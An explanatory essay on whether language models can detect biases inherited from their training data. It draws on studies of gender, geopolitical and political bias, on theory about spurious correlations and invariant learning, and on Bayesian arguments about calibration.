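# Can a model recognise the biases in its own training data, and is it like a person who sees a home environment's biases only after leaving?

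## What does it mean for a model to recognise a bias in its training data?

A language model learns to produce text from a very large collection of existing text, its training data. It picks up the patterns in that text, including slants in which people the writers wrote about, what they took for granted and which opinions they held most often. It is not obvious whether a model can detect these slants itself, because any standard it might judge them by comes from the same data. The model is often compared to a person who grows up in one family, town or country and notices its prejudices only after moving away. Whether a model can recognise its biases, and whether the comparison holds, depends on how training works and on the meanings of "bias" and "recognise", which are both used loosely.

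### From a slant in the data to a slant in the answers

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model receives an enormous quantity of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of its internal connections, to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable next time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and is poor at following instructions.

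Post-training turns the base model into a chat model. Developers fine-tune it on example requests with good answers, then reward the kinds of answers that human raters prefer. For mathematics and code, they can also reward answers that a program can check. "Training data" here includes both the original text used to train the base model and the examples and ratings used in post-training.

Pretraining contains no step that separates a fact from a prejudice. *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2024) starts from the definition of a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of words, which is good to the extent that it matches the distribution of human text. Developers measure the match by cross-entropy, the average of −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the actual next word, and a lower score is better. Suppose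 that in some corpus the words "the nurse said that" lead to "she" nine times in ten and to "he" once. A model that gives "she" a probability of 0.9 and "he" 0.1 scores −(0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1), about 0.33 with natural logarithms. A model that gives each pronoun 0.5 scores 0.69. Training therefore pushes the model towards the nine-to-one split, whether the split reflects the make-up of the profession, the habits of novelists or a mistake in collecting the text.

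In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) traced gender imbalance across occupations from a training corpus to a model's output. They used OLMo 7B, whose pretraining corpus, Dolma, is public. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled documents from Dolma and counted the male and female words in sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 occupations leaned female. They then gave the base model openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]" and counted again. On average, the female share was 8.5 percentage points lower than in the corpus, so the base model exaggerated the imbalance. In two post-trained versions, the female share was 10.5 and 27.1 points higher than in the corpus. Part of the difference between the base and post-trained models may come from the prompts, since the post-trained versions received questions and the base model received unfinished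 sentences. In both post-trained versions, the female share relative to the corpus was lowest for installation and repair jobs, at 3.35 points below the corpus in one version and 7.13 above it in the other.

### Bias as departure from a standard

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use "bias" in an old, neutral sense, in which it "simply refers to deviation from a standard". The standard may be statistical, such as the true value in a population, or moral. In this sense, we can't say whether a model is biased until we specify the standard it should meet.

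Training data can be biased relative to several standards. An unrepresentative sample differs in make-up from the population it stands for. Thaler and colleagues, for example, cite a count in which fewer than 18% of Wikipedia's biographies were about women. A wrong or prejudiced label differs from the accurate one, or from the one a fair judge would have given. Labels are the judgements that people attach to examples, including the ratings in post-training, and a rater who marks down answers for their dialect teaches the model to do the same. A spurious correlation holds in the training data but fails where people use the model. An association can also be unfair even when it is statistically accurate.

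Resnik shows what is odd about unfair associations with three statements about nurses, each true on average in present-day America: a nurse is a kind of healthcare worker, is likely to wear blue clothing at work, and is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is part of what the word "nurse" means. The second happens to be true now and is harmless to rely on, though it would become a spurious correlation in a hospital whose nurses wear green. The third also happens to be true now, but a party guest who assumed that the women were nurses and the men were something else would give justified offence. The statistics of text don't capture these differences, because "nurse" often appears near both "hospital" and "she".

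A learner needs some prior leaning to go beyond the examples it has met, since any finite set of examples fits countless rules, so not every leaning is a fault. Resnik defines bias in this neutral sense as 1/D(P(o|a) ‖ P(o)). Here P(o) is the probability of an output o before the model takes its input into account, and P(o|a) is the probability given the input a. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are the same. Something that gives the same answers whatever the evidence therefore has infinite bias, and anything useful has some bias.

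Harmful bias needs a norm as well. Here Resnik compares the model's outputs with those it would give if the input lacked whatever the norm forbids it to use, such as a person's sex. (His formula again inverts the divergence, which would give the worst possible score to a model that ignored sex altogether; the idea calls for the divergence itself.)

Resnik concludes that harmful bias is inevitable in language models as developers now build them, because word prediction gives a model no basis for separating the meaning of "nurse" from what society associates with nurses. He doubts that training on human ratings can fix this, because developers deliberately keep the model close to its pretrained state to preserve what it learned, and because the ratings introduce the leanings of a much smaller group of people. He concedes that he has no proof. His argument does show that the training objective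 doesn't require a model to make the distinction. A model might still learn it, for instance from the many texts in which people complain about stereotypes of nurses, and only experiments can determine whether it does.

### Four abilities under one word

If a model nearly always writes about a woman when a user asks for a story about a nurse, the claim that it "recognises" this bias could refer to any of four abilities.

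| Ability | What the model does in the nurse example | What would show success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting | Flags the pattern in a pile of stories where every nurse is a woman | It flags such piles and passes over piles without the pattern |
| Reporting | Gives a figure for how often its own nurses are women | The figure matches a count over many of its stories |
| Tracing | Names the part of its training that produced the habit | Changing that part of the training changes the stories |
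| Correcting | Writes stories that meet a stated standard | A new count meets the standard, and the carpenters have not become implausible |

Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at another. A model may have learned from writing about stereotypes to flag the stereotype in other people's stories, yet still produce it in its own. Resnik cites experiments in which models described African Americans favourably when asked directly but still showed prejudice against their dialect. A bias can also be corrected without the model reporting it. The post-trained versions of OLMo wrote about more women because their developers had altered them, and one version overcorrected, giving most occupations a larger share of women than they have in the real workforce.

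Correcting a bias also requires choosing a standard, and spotting a pattern is not enough to choose one. For example, if a model makes its fictional nurses women exactly as often as real nurses are, its output is representative but still breaks a rule against guessing sex from occupation.

### Mistaking the source

Tracing is the hardest of the four to check, because even researchers have trouble finding where a bias entered. The usual explanation is that a model inherits its biases from text people wrote. The British government's guidance *AI Insights*, updated in March 2026, calls bias in language models unavoidable for this reason.

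In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested that answer for geopolitical bias, meaning here a systematic preference for one country over another in matched disputes. They tested seven base models, from seven developers in the United States, France and China, and the chat model made from each. They gave the models short accounts of a dispute, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft that had entered another country's airspace, and filled in the names from 28 pairs of countries. They asked which country had acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which had acted less justifiably. They balanced the order of the names and the roles of aggressor and defender. Their main results use only the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the two questions mostly drew opposite preferences, as they should if a model really favours one country. They scored the models in log-odds,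 the natural logarithm of the odds of favouring China, so 0 is neutral and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1.

Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 shifted most between its base and chat models. The base model scored −0.15, statistically indistinguishable from neutral, and the chat model scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. The score moved towards the developer's side in six of the seven pairs, falling for all three Western developers and rising for three of the four Chinese ones. The exception was Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI. The preference extended even to invented countries, as Qwen's chat model favoured "Zhaodong" and disfavoured "Bretherland".

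Qwen's case is hard to explain as a preference inherited directly from Chinese text. The evidence for the general claim is weaker. If each shift were equally likely to go in either direction, a result at least this lopsided would occur one time in eight. All the models were small, with 7 to 9 billion weights, and only Qwen ended clearly on China's side. The base model of GLM, from the Chinese company Zhipu, already scored −1.47, an outlier that Bladon and Bent treat separately. When Qwen's chat model wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing, its score fell to +0.84. The base models may also have held preferences that a forced choice between two letters doesn't reveal, in which case post-training exposed an existing bias. Bladon and Bent cannot rule this out in general, and they do not know which step of post-training caused the shifts.

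Other biases do seem to start in pretraining. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied 32 cognitive biases, which are departures from a standard of rational choice. One example is anchoring, where an irrelevant number in the question pulls the answer towards it. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, and repeated this with different random seeds. Models that shared a base had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data. Because the swap changes one ingredient at a time, it is good evidence about causes, but it doesn't test the other parts of a company's post-training. The finding about anchoring and Bladon and Bent's finding about Qwen could therefore both be right.

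The evidence linking a model's political leanings to its training data is correlational. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every corpus they sampled, by factors from 1.66 to 6.29. Across eight policy issues, the positions in a corpus and those of the model trained on it correlated at 0.88 on average, and the match was already present in most base models. Eight issues is a small sample, and a correlation does not show that training on different documents would have produced a model with different positions. The researchers use the word "stances" instead of "bias" because they do not assume that the data ought to be balanced.

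The example of nurses and engineers shows that one habit can have more than one source. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, studied OLMo 3, whose developers released a version from each stage of training. They asked for stories about workers in 15 occupations, without specifying gender. Compared with the base model, the odds that a worker was female were 2.31 times as high after fine-tuning on example answers, 2.77 times after training on preferred answers and 3.14 times after training on checkable tasks. A job whose workers were women in half of the base model's stories would have about 70% women after the first of these stages and 76% after the last. For all but the most male-dominated jobs, the stories had a higher share of women than the US workforce does.

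Gadhia and colleagues searched the fine-tuning data for the cause of the shift towards women. They found only 7.7% more female words than male ones, too few to explain the shift, and the data's mentions of the 15 occupations leaned mostly male. The fine-tuned model also kept the base model's ordering of occupations, in which nurses were women more often than doctors, and doctors more often than engineers. So the stereotype goes back to pretraining, while the general rise in women came later, from a cause the researchers have not identified even with access to the data. A model that attributed its female nurses to "biased internet text" would be repeating a common explanation that accounts for at most part of the pattern.

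### The comparison with leaving home

The comparison between a model and a person who has never left home combines three claims, any of which could be false even if the other two were true.

One claim is that people cannot see the bias of the environment that formed their beliefs while they remain in it. This is stronger than the bias blind spot, the tendency psychologists have found in people to see biases more readily in others than in themselves, because a tendency allows for exceptions. A single person who stayed in the environment and recognised its bias would refute the claim in its strict form.

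Another claim is that leaving a home environment reveals its biases. Testing this requires comparing people who left with similar people who stayed. The memories of those who left aren't enough, because they may have had doubts to begin with. The test also needs a way to tell whether someone has noticed a bias or merely exchanged it for the bias of the new place.

The remaining claim is that a model is in the insider's position. This has some support, because everything a model has learned comes from its training data, and a mathematical proof shows that data alone can be insufficient to reveal a bias. But a corpus gathered from across the internet contains writing from many countries and generations, much of it critical of the others, and few homes offer such a range of views. The claim fits chat models even less well, because post-training has already moved them from one environment into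 another. Qwen seems to have picked up its preference for China during post-training.

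## Can a bias be found from the data alone?

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022), a paper on spurious correlations, proves that examples and their answers, however many, are not enough for a learner to tell which of its features are spurious. Features are the clues available to the learner. A spurious feature's relationship to the right answer changes between environments, meaning the sources or settings the data might come from, while an invariant feature's relationship stays the same in all of them. A learner that could tell which of its features were spurious would have found its bias, at least by the standard of accuracy in new environments.

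### Two stories that fit the same data

Their example has two features and a label, each with two possible values. Suppose the label is whether a passage describes a nurse or a doctor, with equal numbers of each. The features are whether the passage mentions a ward and whether it uses "she". Each is a clue that points to a nurse if present and to a doctor if absent. Half the passages come from novels and half from newspapers, but someone has shuffled them together and lost the record of which came from where. In the mix, both clues are right in 63.75% of passages, only the ward clue in 11.25%, only the pronoun in 21.25% and neither in 3.75%. Overall, the ward clue is right 75% of the time and the pronoun 85%.

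These numbers could arise because the ward clue is the reliable one. In this "ward story", it is right 75% of the time in both novels and newspapers, while the pronoun is right 80% of the time in novels and 90% in newspapers, an average of 85%. Within each source, the two clues are right or wrong independently of each other. Both are therefore right in 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375 of the passages, only the ward clue in 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125, only the pronoun in 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125, and neither in 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375.

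In the "pronoun story", the pronoun is right 85% of the time in both novels and newspapers. The ward clue is right 80% of the time in novels and 70% in newspapers, for an average of 75%. The same multiplication as before gives the same four numbers, but sorting the passages by source distinguishes the stories.

| | Pooled | Ward story, novels | Ward story, newspapers | Pronoun story, novels | Pronoun story, newspapers |
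|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both clues right | 0.6375 | 0.600 | 0.675 | 0.680 | 0.595 |
| Only the ward clue right | 0.1125 | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0.120 | 0.105 |
| Only the pronoun right | 0.2125 | 0.200 | 0.225 | 0.170 | 0.255 |
| Neither right | 0.0375 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.045 |
| Ward clue right in total | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Pronoun right in total | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

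A learner with only the pooled column will favour the pronoun, because the pronoun is right in 65% of the cases where the two clues disagree (0.2125 out of 0.325). This policy is sound on any source if the pronoun story is true. If the ward story is true, it works on the pooled data but may fail badly on a third source.

Lin and colleagues' Theorem 1 extends the example to any pooled data of this kind. Let X_v be the invariant features, X_s the spurious ones, X all the features together and Y the label. For any distribution P(X, Y) pooled from several environments, there are other sets X_v′ and X_s′ that generate the same P(X, Y), with X_v′ ≠ X_v and X_v′ ∩ X_s ≠ ∅. Another choice of invariant features therefore always fits the data equally well but includes at least one spurious feature.

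The proof swaps the roles of the features. With one invariant feature, the rival story draws X_s first, then draws Y with the probabilities that X_s gives it, and finally draws X_v to fit both. The chain rule of probability guarantees that the result is the original distribution:

P(X_s) · P(Y | X_s) · P(X_v | X_s, Y) = P(X_v, X_s, Y)

More data can't help, and neither can a held-out test drawn from the same data, because the stories imply the same probabilities and don't just match on a small sample. But the theorem applies to a learner that has only examples and answers, with no grounds for preferring one story to another.

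### What can break the tie

The most direct remedy is to keep the record of where each example came from. A method called invariant risk minimisation, proposed in 2019, uses this record to look for features that support the same predictions everywhere. In the ward story, a model that relies on the pronoun ought to be 80% confident in novels and 90% confident in newspapers, so no single level of confidence suits both. A model that relies on the ward clue can be 75% confident in both. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, give the usual practical version, which chooses the model Φ that minimises

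Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ ‖∇_{w|w=1} R^e(w · Φ)‖² ]

Here R^e(Φ) is the model's average error in environment e, by the measure used in training. The second term, the penalty, measures how quickly that error would change if someone scaled the model's outputs slightly up or down. It is zero when the outputs' scale already suits that environment. The number λ sets the penalty's weight.

Lin and colleagues tested their example on images of handwritten digits coloured red or green. In one dataset, the digit's shape is reliable and its colour drifts, with the same percentages as in the ward story. A second dataset swaps the roles of shape and colour, as in the pronoun story. In the test images, the drifting feature matches the label only 10% of the time, so a model that relies on it does far worse than guessing.

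The comparison included the method from *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021), which has no environment labels and tries to infer them. It first trains an ordinary model, then splits the examples into two groups in which that model's predictions relate to the answers as differently as possible. In the simplest case, one group holds the examples the model gets right and the other those it gets wrong. An invariant learner then treats the groups as environments and learns to ignore whatever the ordinary model relied on.

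| Training method | Extra information | Test accuracy when shape is reliable | Test accuracy when colour is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Environment inference | None | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Environment labels | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Ordinary training on the reliable feature only | Which feature is reliable | 72.1% | 85.0% |

Colour is the stronger clue in both datasets, so an ordinary model relies on it in both. Environment inference then discards colour, which is correct for one dataset and badly wrong for the other. Its score of 67.2% depended on the assumption that the clue an ordinary model picks up is the false one, which nothing in the data could confirm. The assumption is often reasonable. On photographs in which waterbirds usually appear in front of water, Creager and colleagues improved accuracy on the hardest group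 of images by 18% over ordinary training. They state that the method depends on what the ordinary model has learned.

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, propose more explicit assumptions for data in the form of networks, such as molecules. One is that every spurious feature varies across the training environments, and another is that the invariant and spurious features are never equally informative about the label. They say these assumptions resolve Lin and colleagues' counterexample, but both stories satisfy them, because one clue varies in each story and the pronoun is the stronger clue in all four source columns of the table above. Chen and colleagues' method decides between the stories using an assistant model that must be prone to pick up spurious features, and anyone who uses the method needs some reason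 to think that it is.

Side information is a less demanding remedy than a full set of environment labels. Lin and colleagues suggest using details recorded with each example, such as its date or location, from which their method learns how to split the data. The details must meet two conditions. They must not help predict the label once the learner has the invariant features, and for each spurious feature, some split must change its relationship to the label. A split based on the answers breaks the first condition. For example, sorting passages by whether the ward clue was right would make that clue look 100% reliable in one group and 0% in the other, and the same trick would discredit any clue.

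In one of their experiments, models learned to tell whether people in photographs were smiling, from a training set in which smiling was correlated with gender. A model trained in the ordinary way was 47.6% accurate on the group where it did worst. Their method did no better with one extra annotation per photograph. With seven, such as whether the person was young or wore glasses, it reached 67.3% without using gender labels. Invariant risk minimisation, which used gender labels, reached 75.0%.

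Even when every example is labelled with its environment, a spurious feature can go undetected. In *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, Patel (2026) shows which sets of features pass an invariance test when the environments are varied enough. A set passes if it contains every direct cause of the label and none of its effects, so it can include irrelevant features. If no environment disturbs a particular effect of the label, that effect can pass too, even though it is spurious. Testing for invariance on a finite sample is also error-prone. Two natural test designs that should have raised false alarms 5% of the time raised them 49% and 100% of the time.

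### How different the environments must be

If novels and newspapers used "she" in exactly the same way, knowing which passages were which would not help. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, measure the useful difference between environments with a number γ (gamma). For each spurious feature j, they take its average value in each environment among examples with the same invariant features, and call the gap between the highest and lowest environments Δ_j. Then

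γ = √E[max_j Δ_j²]

where E averages over the examples. Gamma is thus the typical size of the largest gap.

Zhou and colleagues analyse a case in which all relationships are linear and the environments differ only in how strongly the label shows up in the spurious features. If that strength is the same everywhere, γ is zero and no amount of data can identify the invariant features. A person who moves between two towns with the same prejudice is in a similar position. When γ is above zero, accurate recovery becomes possible once the number of examples per environment passes a threshold proportional to

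k(d − k) / (|E| γ²)

where d is the number of dimensions in the data, k is how many of them are invariant and |E| is the number of environments. Doubling γ cuts the required data to a quarter. Doubling the number of environments halves what each must supply, which leaves the total unchanged. A few very different sources can therefore be worth more than many similar ones.

This formula assumes that the environments differ in every spurious respect. γ can be large because one feature varies a great deal, even if another stays the same across environments. Zhou and colleagues' general condition for exposing every spurious dimension requires at least d − k + 1 environments, one more than the number of spurious dimensions, although fewer can suffice when the data have a simpler structure. In their simulations, the share of invariant features recovered rose from 20% to 100% when γ increased from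 0.1 to 0.6, and from 70% to 100% when the number of examples increased from 200 to 2,000.

The data can also contain enough information to recover the invariant feature, but recovering it may take too much computation to be practical. Zhou and colleagues construct datasets in which an exhaustive search finds the feature from a manageable number of examples. Any fast algorithm that did the same would solve another search problem that they assume to be hard. The result applies to the worst case and depends on that assumption, which they do not derive from better-known conjectures. In their simulations, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search.

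### Scattered errors and shared errors

A learner can sometimes correct wrong labels without any record of who supplied them. Suppose three teachers mark the same yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong on 30% of them. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least two teachers are, which happens 21.6% of the time (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216). With eleven such teachers, the majority is wrong 7.8% of the time. But if the teachers are all wrong on the same questions, the majority is wrong 30% of the time, however many teachers there are.

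Anyone who compares the marks of three teachers with independent errors can see that something is wrong, because the teachers disagree on 63% of the questions. If the teachers share their errors, they never disagree, so comparing their marks reveals no problem.

An early demonstration that a model can benefit from scattered errors came from chess. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the next move in online games whose players were all rated below a chosen limit. The models had no information about which moves were good except the results of the games. Models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a level of about 1500, but only when the researchers set a parameter called temperature close to zero. At a temperature of 1, a model plays each move as often as it predicts a player in the data would. Close to zero, it almost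 always plays the move it predicts is most likely, which works like a vote among the players. Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions, presumably those where many players blunder in different ways.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these players' moves were too alike. They found less variety in the moves of the stronger groups, although they could measure it only in common positions. Their explanation fits the calculation about the teachers, because voting removes the mistakes that players make separately but keeps those that most of them make.

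*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, tested the idea on invented facts. They simulated 100 writers, each of whom knew a random 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest. A language model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Most writers were wrong about any given fact, but their wrong answers were scattered over many possibilities, so the right answer was still the most common.

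Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share their misconceptions, so voting can fail. A model can still do better than its sources if people write more about subjects they understand. With two writers, the model can beat both only if, on average, the writer who is better on a question is also more likely to write about it. This could help with mistakes about tax law, where lawyers write a good deal of the text. It is less likely to help with a prejudice about nurses, since people who hold it may write about nurses as much as anyone else.

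In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) compared scattered and shared errors by training small language models from scratch. Each mathematical problem appeared twice in the training data, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then added up the probabilities a model gave to the correct solution and to every wrong solution his error generator could have produced, and measured the correct solution's share of that total. A model that only copied the frequencies in its data would score 50%.

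In a model with 86 million weights, the correct solutions received 59.0% when the errors were random and 48.8% when one false rule produced all the errors. The second figure was slightly below 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter, so the model showed no preference for the truth over a consistent falsehood. Tests on models with up to about 3 billion weights showed the same difference between random and consistent errors. Models also failed to correct consistent swaps in Wikipedia text, such as "Japan" for every "France". When the false rule was more common than the true one, by 60 to 40, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons.

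The effect of random errors is smaller than Krestnikov first thought. An earlier version of the paper compared the correct solution with only one wrong one, which exaggerated the models' preference for truth, and he withdrew three claims that the better measure did not support. The models did prefer the correct solution to one type of consistent error, which corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution, and he has no tested explanation for this. These models are also far smaller than commercial ones, and a large model can draw on other resources, such as texts that explain why a common belief is wrong.

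### How many environments does the web contain?

A corpus gathered from the web is only partly like the shuffled pile. *Invariant Language Modeling* (Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues, 2021) observes that text comes from different environments, such as encyclopaedias, news and social media. These sources can help expose a bias even when they all lean the same way, if some lean more strongly than others. In the ward story, "she" suggested a nurse in both novels and newspapers, and the difference between 80% and 90% was enough to identify it as the drifting clue. The left-leaning majority that Ceron and colleagues found was much larger in some corpora than in others, so a learner that knew which corpus each text came from would have some variation to work with.

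Records of where documents came from often survive as well. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting each document's web address in front of its text during pretraining, which made learning more efficient in models with 600 million to 8 billion weights. Follow-up tests indicated that the addresses help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with addresses on 60 billion tokens matched one trained without them on 100 billion, while labels for quality or topic did not speed up training.

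A passage's spelling, vocabulary and references to events usually give evidence of its origin, even without a source label. Identifying the source helps a model predict the next word, so ordinary pretraining rewards it for learning how sources differ. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained without source labels were better at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short prompt than models trained with them. A model may therefore learn that "doctor" is followed by "he" more often in old newspapers than in recent ones, but the training objective doesn't require it to treat that difference as a reason to distrust the association.

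Attempts to add such a requirement have worked best when researchers designed the environments themselves. Peyrard and colleagues created a second environment by changing the gendered words in part of a set of Wikipedia articles. A version of invariant training then left less gender bias than ordinary training, but the two methods performed equally well when the altered part was nearly as large as the unaltered part. Grunenwald and colleagues built pairs of environments from book reviews, news articles and film plots, with a misleading shortcut that was stronger in one environment of each pair. When the shortcut reversed in the test data, invariant risk minimisation beat ordinary training in all nine experiments, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data like the training set, it was 2.2 to 11.7 points worse, because it had stopped using the shortcut, which still worked there.

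Natural divisions have been less useful. Grunenwald and colleagues review earlier studies that found little benefit from treating genres of text as environments, and no consistent advantage across a broader set of tasks. One likely reason is that natural divisions fail a condition set by Lin and colleagues, that once a learner has the invariant features, knowing the source must not help it predict the answer. For a language model the answer is the next word, and a novelist and a reporter will often choose different words to describe the same event. Almost every pattern in language then varies between sources, including many that are worth keeping. Peyrard and colleagues accept that the choice of environments determines which correlations count as spurious, so someone has to decide which differences matter, using a standard from outside the data.

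A model might instead learn which sources to trust. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), researchers fine-tuned language models on statements marked with one of two tags, one used for reliable statements and the other for unreliable ones. When the models later trained on new statements, they learned more from those with the reliable tag, although nobody had programmed them to. But the models learned to favour that tag because the statements carrying it helped predict other training examples. By that test, a source that repeats an error found throughout the corpus looks reliable, and one that corrects it may not.

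Whether the web contains enough environments therefore depends on the bias. Assumptions about nurses differ between decades, countries and kinds of writing, so there is variation to find. Other biases hardly vary within the corpus. Nearly every document on the web exists because someone wrote it and someone put it online. However the corpus is divided by date, language or author, it contains no environment of people who don't write, apart from transcribed interviews and similar documents. So for a bias that comes from their absence, γ stays close to zero even as the corpus grows.

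## Can a learner check itself by standards it learned from the same source?

In an invented example, an employer has records of 1,000 past applicants from each of two groups, and in each group 500 people would do the job well. The assessors recorded all 500 of these people in the first group as suitable, but only 300 of the 500 in the second. They never recorded an unsuitable applicant as suitable. A model that learns from these records to estimate an applicant's chance of being suitable gives members of the first group 50% and members of the second 30%.

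The developers then test the model on records they held back from training. The assessors approved 30% of the held-back applicants from the second group, just as the model predicted. The model is perfectly calibrated, meaning that 30% of the cases to which it gives a 30% probability turn out positive. But a case counts as positive if an assessor approved it, and the assessors made the same mistake in the held-back records as in the rest.

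To expose the error, the employer needs a measurement that doesn't depend on the assessors' judgement. It could hire a random sample from each group, regardless of how the assessors or the model rated them, and measure their work by a standard the assessors had no part in setting. About half of each sample would do well. Following up only the people the assessors approved wouldn't reveal the error, because in this example all of them do well, whichever group they come from. Supervisors' ratings would also fail to reveal it if the supervisors shared the assessors' prejudice.

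### Stricter tests on the same records

Calibration comes in stronger and weaker forms. In *On Individual Risk* (2014), the statistician Philip Dawid imagines a place where wet and dry days alternate. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day is calibrated overall but has missed the pattern. Checking only the odd-numbered days reveals the failure, because it rains on all of them or none. Dawid's strictest test checks calibration on any subset of days that someone could pick using the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days.

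Tests like these would catch a hiring model that had learned the records poorly, for instance by ignoring differences between types of job, but not the assessors' prejudice, because the assessors supplied the outcomes in every subset. Dawid also reports that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass every such test, the difference between their forecasts must shrink towards zero. Two hiring models could therefore agree closely because both had learned the records well, so their agreement wouldn't be evidence that the records were right.

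### Certain of its own calibration

An older result, from Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), concerns what a coherent Bayesian forecaster should believe about its own calibration. Such a forecaster assigns a probability to everything that might be observed, updates those probabilities on the evidence, and keeps them consistent with the laws of probability.

Each evening the forecaster gives a probability of rain for the next day, already knowing whether it rained today. Someone else picks out test days, by any rule that uses only what the forecaster knew when making the forecast. After k days, let p_k be the share of test days on which it rained and π_k the average forecast for those days. If the number of test days grows without limit, then the forecaster's own probabilities make it certain that

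p_k − π_k → 0

A forecaster who gives rain a 30% chance expects an average error of zero: 0.3 × (1 − 0.3) + 0.7 × (0 − 0.3) = 0. Single errors may be large, but the forecaster can't expect the forecast to be too high or too low on average.

Dawid found this troubling. Suppose the forecaster names a temperature each day that they think the actual temperature is equally likely to be above or below, and it is above on 80 days out of 100. By the forecaster's own probabilities, each day was like an independent toss of a fair coin, so the chance of at least 80 such days was less than one in a billion. Most people would conclude that the forecasts were too low and raise them. But a coherent Bayesian has already used all the earlier outcomes in making today's forecast, so adjusting it again would give one event two probabilities based on the same information. Dawid thought that forecasters should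 still treat their own probabilities as provisional, as they would treat the output of a statistical program. He accepted that this was incoherent and was not guaranteed to improve their forecasts.

The theorem depends on feedback. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviews the case without it. If the order of the events doesn't affect a forecaster's probabilities, and the forecaster never learns the outcomes, they expect to be calibrated only if the events also seem independent to them. Someone who answers a hundred quiz questions before seeing any of the answers can therefore coherently suspect that they are overconfident in general. A language model in use is often in a similar position, since it may never receive the correct answer to a question it has answered.

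The philosopher Gordon Belot considers the Bayesian's certainty a fault. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (Belot 2013) describes weather that would make any forecaster badly calibrated. It snows whenever the forecast chance of snow is below 50% and stays clear otherwise, so every forecast below 50% is too low and the rest are too high. Belot proves that failures of calibration are "typical" in a sense taken from topology. Roughly, whatever the weather has been so far, it could continue in a way that spoils the forecaster's calibration, and this could happen infinitely many times. *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), whose title uses an old word for pride, extends the complaint from calibration to finding the truth. A Bayesian must be certain of success even at tasks where failure is typical, and Belot argues that this rules out a reasonable modesty.

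One reply is that "typical" in this sense doesn't mean probable. Nielsen and Stewart (2019) point out in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* that if someone tosses a fair coin forever, the share of heads settles at one half with probability one, yet the sequences in which this happens are topologically rare. Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues (2018) argue in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* that Belot's standard is self-defeating, because obeying it would require extreme opinions about such long-run frequencies. They prefer to call Bayesians modest if new evidence can resolve their disagreements. Nielsen and Stewart answer that Belot only needs modesty about success to be permissible, not compulsory.

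In *Bayesian Humility* (2016), Elga allows Bayesians to doubt that their opinions will converge on the truth by giving up countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an endless list of mutually exclusive possibilities is the sum of their probabilities. Gong and colleagues object in the journal *Ergo* that the "modest" probabilities proposed by Elga and by Nielsen and Stewart can lead to certainty about a false hypothesis. The dispute may matter less for some problems. In *Pride and Probability* (2024), Zaffora Blando identifies several classes of problem in which success is typical even in Belot's sense, although this does not hold for problems of every complexity.

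Belot's critics are right that the theorem is about what a forecaster believes, and that the belief need not be foolish. The statistician Joseph Kadane, in a published comment on Dawid's paper, said he didn't find it unreasonable to expect to learn, in the infinitely far future, all that can be learned about tomorrow's rain. But he also observed that someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no even-numbered day is coherent. That person is also certain of being calibrated. Belot and Dawid are therefore right to distrust this certainty. Bad forecasters have it as much as good ones, so it isn't evidence that a forecaster is good.

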